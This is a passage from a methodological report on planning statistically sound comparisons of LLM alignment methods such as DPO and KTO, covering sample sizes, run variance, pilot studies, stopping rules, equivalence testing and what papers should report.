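With eight methods, the laboratory can compare seven variants with DPO or compare all 28 pairs. A Bonferroni correction sets the error rate for each test at 0.71% in the first case and 0.18% in the second. The run variance is easier to estimate if the study pools it over all eight methods, because five runs per method then give 32 degrees of freedom instead of the eight from a single pair.

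| Runs per method | Items for 7 comparisons with DPO | Items for all 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,100 | 10,800 |
| 10 | 1,570 | 2,230 |

These figures give each comparison 80% power, assuming one answer per item and no judge errors. For all 28 pairs, at 1 cent per verdict, ten runs cost about $3,400 in total and five runs about $5,500. If only the comparisons with DPO matter, it is more efficient to give DPO more runs than the other methods, because each DPO run makes all seven comparisons more precise.

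As results come in, the laboratory could also shift effort towards comparing the models with the closest scores. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) treats this as choosing which model to evaluate next under a fixed budget. It warns that if the hardest items come first, the models that have answered fewer items look worse than they are. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), adaptive allocation usually ranked models better than random sampling with the same budget, but the advantage shrank as the budget grew. Those adaptive tests used at most 100 items per model on average, so they provide little evidence about a design with thousands.

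### A pilot study

All the item counts above depend on three variances that the laboratory has to estimate. A pilot could train each method three times and collect four answers from every model to each of 300 prompts. That makes 7,200 answers and costs about $190 with a judge. The laboratory then works through the following steps:

1. For the answer variance, take the share p of a model's four answers to a prompt that pass, calculate p(1 − p) × 4/3, and average the results over all models and prompts.
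2. For the data variance, average each method's results on every prompt, subtract one method's average from the other's, and take the variance of these differences across prompts. Then subtract the answer noise left in them, 2 × 0.15 / (3 × 4) = 0.025. An observed variance of 0.075 implies a data variance of 0.05.
3. For the run variance, take the variance of the three runs' scores within each method, average the two, and subtract 0.15 / (300 × 4) = 0.000125. An observed variance of 0.000225 implies a run variance of 0.0001.
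4. Have people and a second judge score a random sample of the answers, to estimate the first judge's error rate and see whether it favours one method.
5. Put the estimates into the formula and compare the cost of every design that reaches the target.

Without repeated answers, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, a model's particular strength on an item can't be separated from noise. But only some of the items need repeating. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, spread 1,100 answers over 880 coding tasks by repeating a random 220 of them, chosen before they saw any results. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave a narrower interval on average than the same number of answers chosen at random. Their intervals describe the score on those 880 tasks, so they leave out data noise.

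Evaluators who collect repeated verdicts need to check that each repeat is a new judgment. Anand found that in one experiment the online service had returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Messing used a decomposition of 141 safety items to project the error and cost of 360 designs, which shows how much a pilot can save. Three judges with three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of everything would cut it by only another 5% and raise the cost to 120 times the original.

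The run variance is the hardest of the three to estimate. In the example, more than half of the observed variance between runs is answer noise, and the rest is estimated from three runs per method. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, trained a model with SimPO twice and got 57.2% both times. Taken alone, that would suggest no variation between runs, but two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculated its seed requirements from six runs and describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

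An estimate of run-to-run variation borrowed from another study can also be badly wrong. *What Broke & Why* measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between reinforcement learning runs, and at that level detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 runs per method. The variation also depends on the benchmark. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one question-answering test, but fewer than chance would produce on HellaSwag.

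It is therefore safer to plan for a run variance above the estimate. With three runs per method, the upper limit of a one-sided 80% interval is about 1.56 times the estimated standard deviation. If the true standard deviation were that high, a ten-run design would need about 1,210 items instead of 850, while a five-run design would need 6,240 instead of 1,470 (taking the variance as known in each case). The ten-run design costs more but protects much better against underestimating the variance.

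### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to fix R, N and K in advance and test once. If the result narrowly misses significance, the laboratory reports that and does not add runs.

A laboratory that wants the option to stop early can plan one interim look under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. In the ten-run design with 870 items, it would test after five runs per method and stop if the p-value were below 0.005. Otherwise it would complete all ten runs and require a p-value below 0.048. This keeps the overall false-positive rate within 5% and hardly affects power. If the true gap is 3 points, about a quarter of such studies would stop at the interim look.

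### Showing that two methods are practically equal

To show that two methods are equal, and not just that no significant difference turned up, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new method is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

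In Li's results, neither KTO nor a version of DPO with a hinge loss differed significantly from DPO. If we take the reported standard deviations at face value, the 90% interval across runs for the difference from DPO is −2.7 to 2.9 points for the hinge version and −1.9 to 3.3 for KTO. But with a margin of 3 points, only the hinge version counts as practically equal to DPO, and only on those GSM8K problems.

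A study has an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal methods differ by less than a chosen margin if that margin is 2.93 standard errors. For a margin of 3 points, that takes about 940 items with ten runs per method, slightly more than the 850 needed to detect a gap of 3 points. A margin of 1.5 points takes about 12,800 items with ten runs per method or 4,000 with twenty, and a margin of 1 point requires at least 18 runs per method. Li's claim that changing the loss function matters by only about 1 point would need a study of that size. These figures assume that the run variance is known.

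### What a paper should report

Many papers leave out details that readers need to check a comparison. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems using a judge, 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its version and 46% reported any uncertainty. Only 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 16% controlled the order in which the judge saw the responses. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its response came first, more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons.

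A paper that claims one alignment method is better than another should report:

- the smallest gap that would matter, the planned comparisons and the stopping rule, all fixed before the final evaluation
- the number of training runs per method and the score of each, including failed runs
- how many settings the researchers tried for each method, and on which prompts they chose among them
- the number of items, how the researchers selected them, and the number of answers per item
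- the judge's exact version and instructions, how the researchers handled response order, and how often the judge agreed with people on these methods' responses
- the gap with a confidence interval that covers both runs and items, and the minimum detectable effect of the design
- the result for every item, answer and run, so that others can make paired comparisons and plan their own studies
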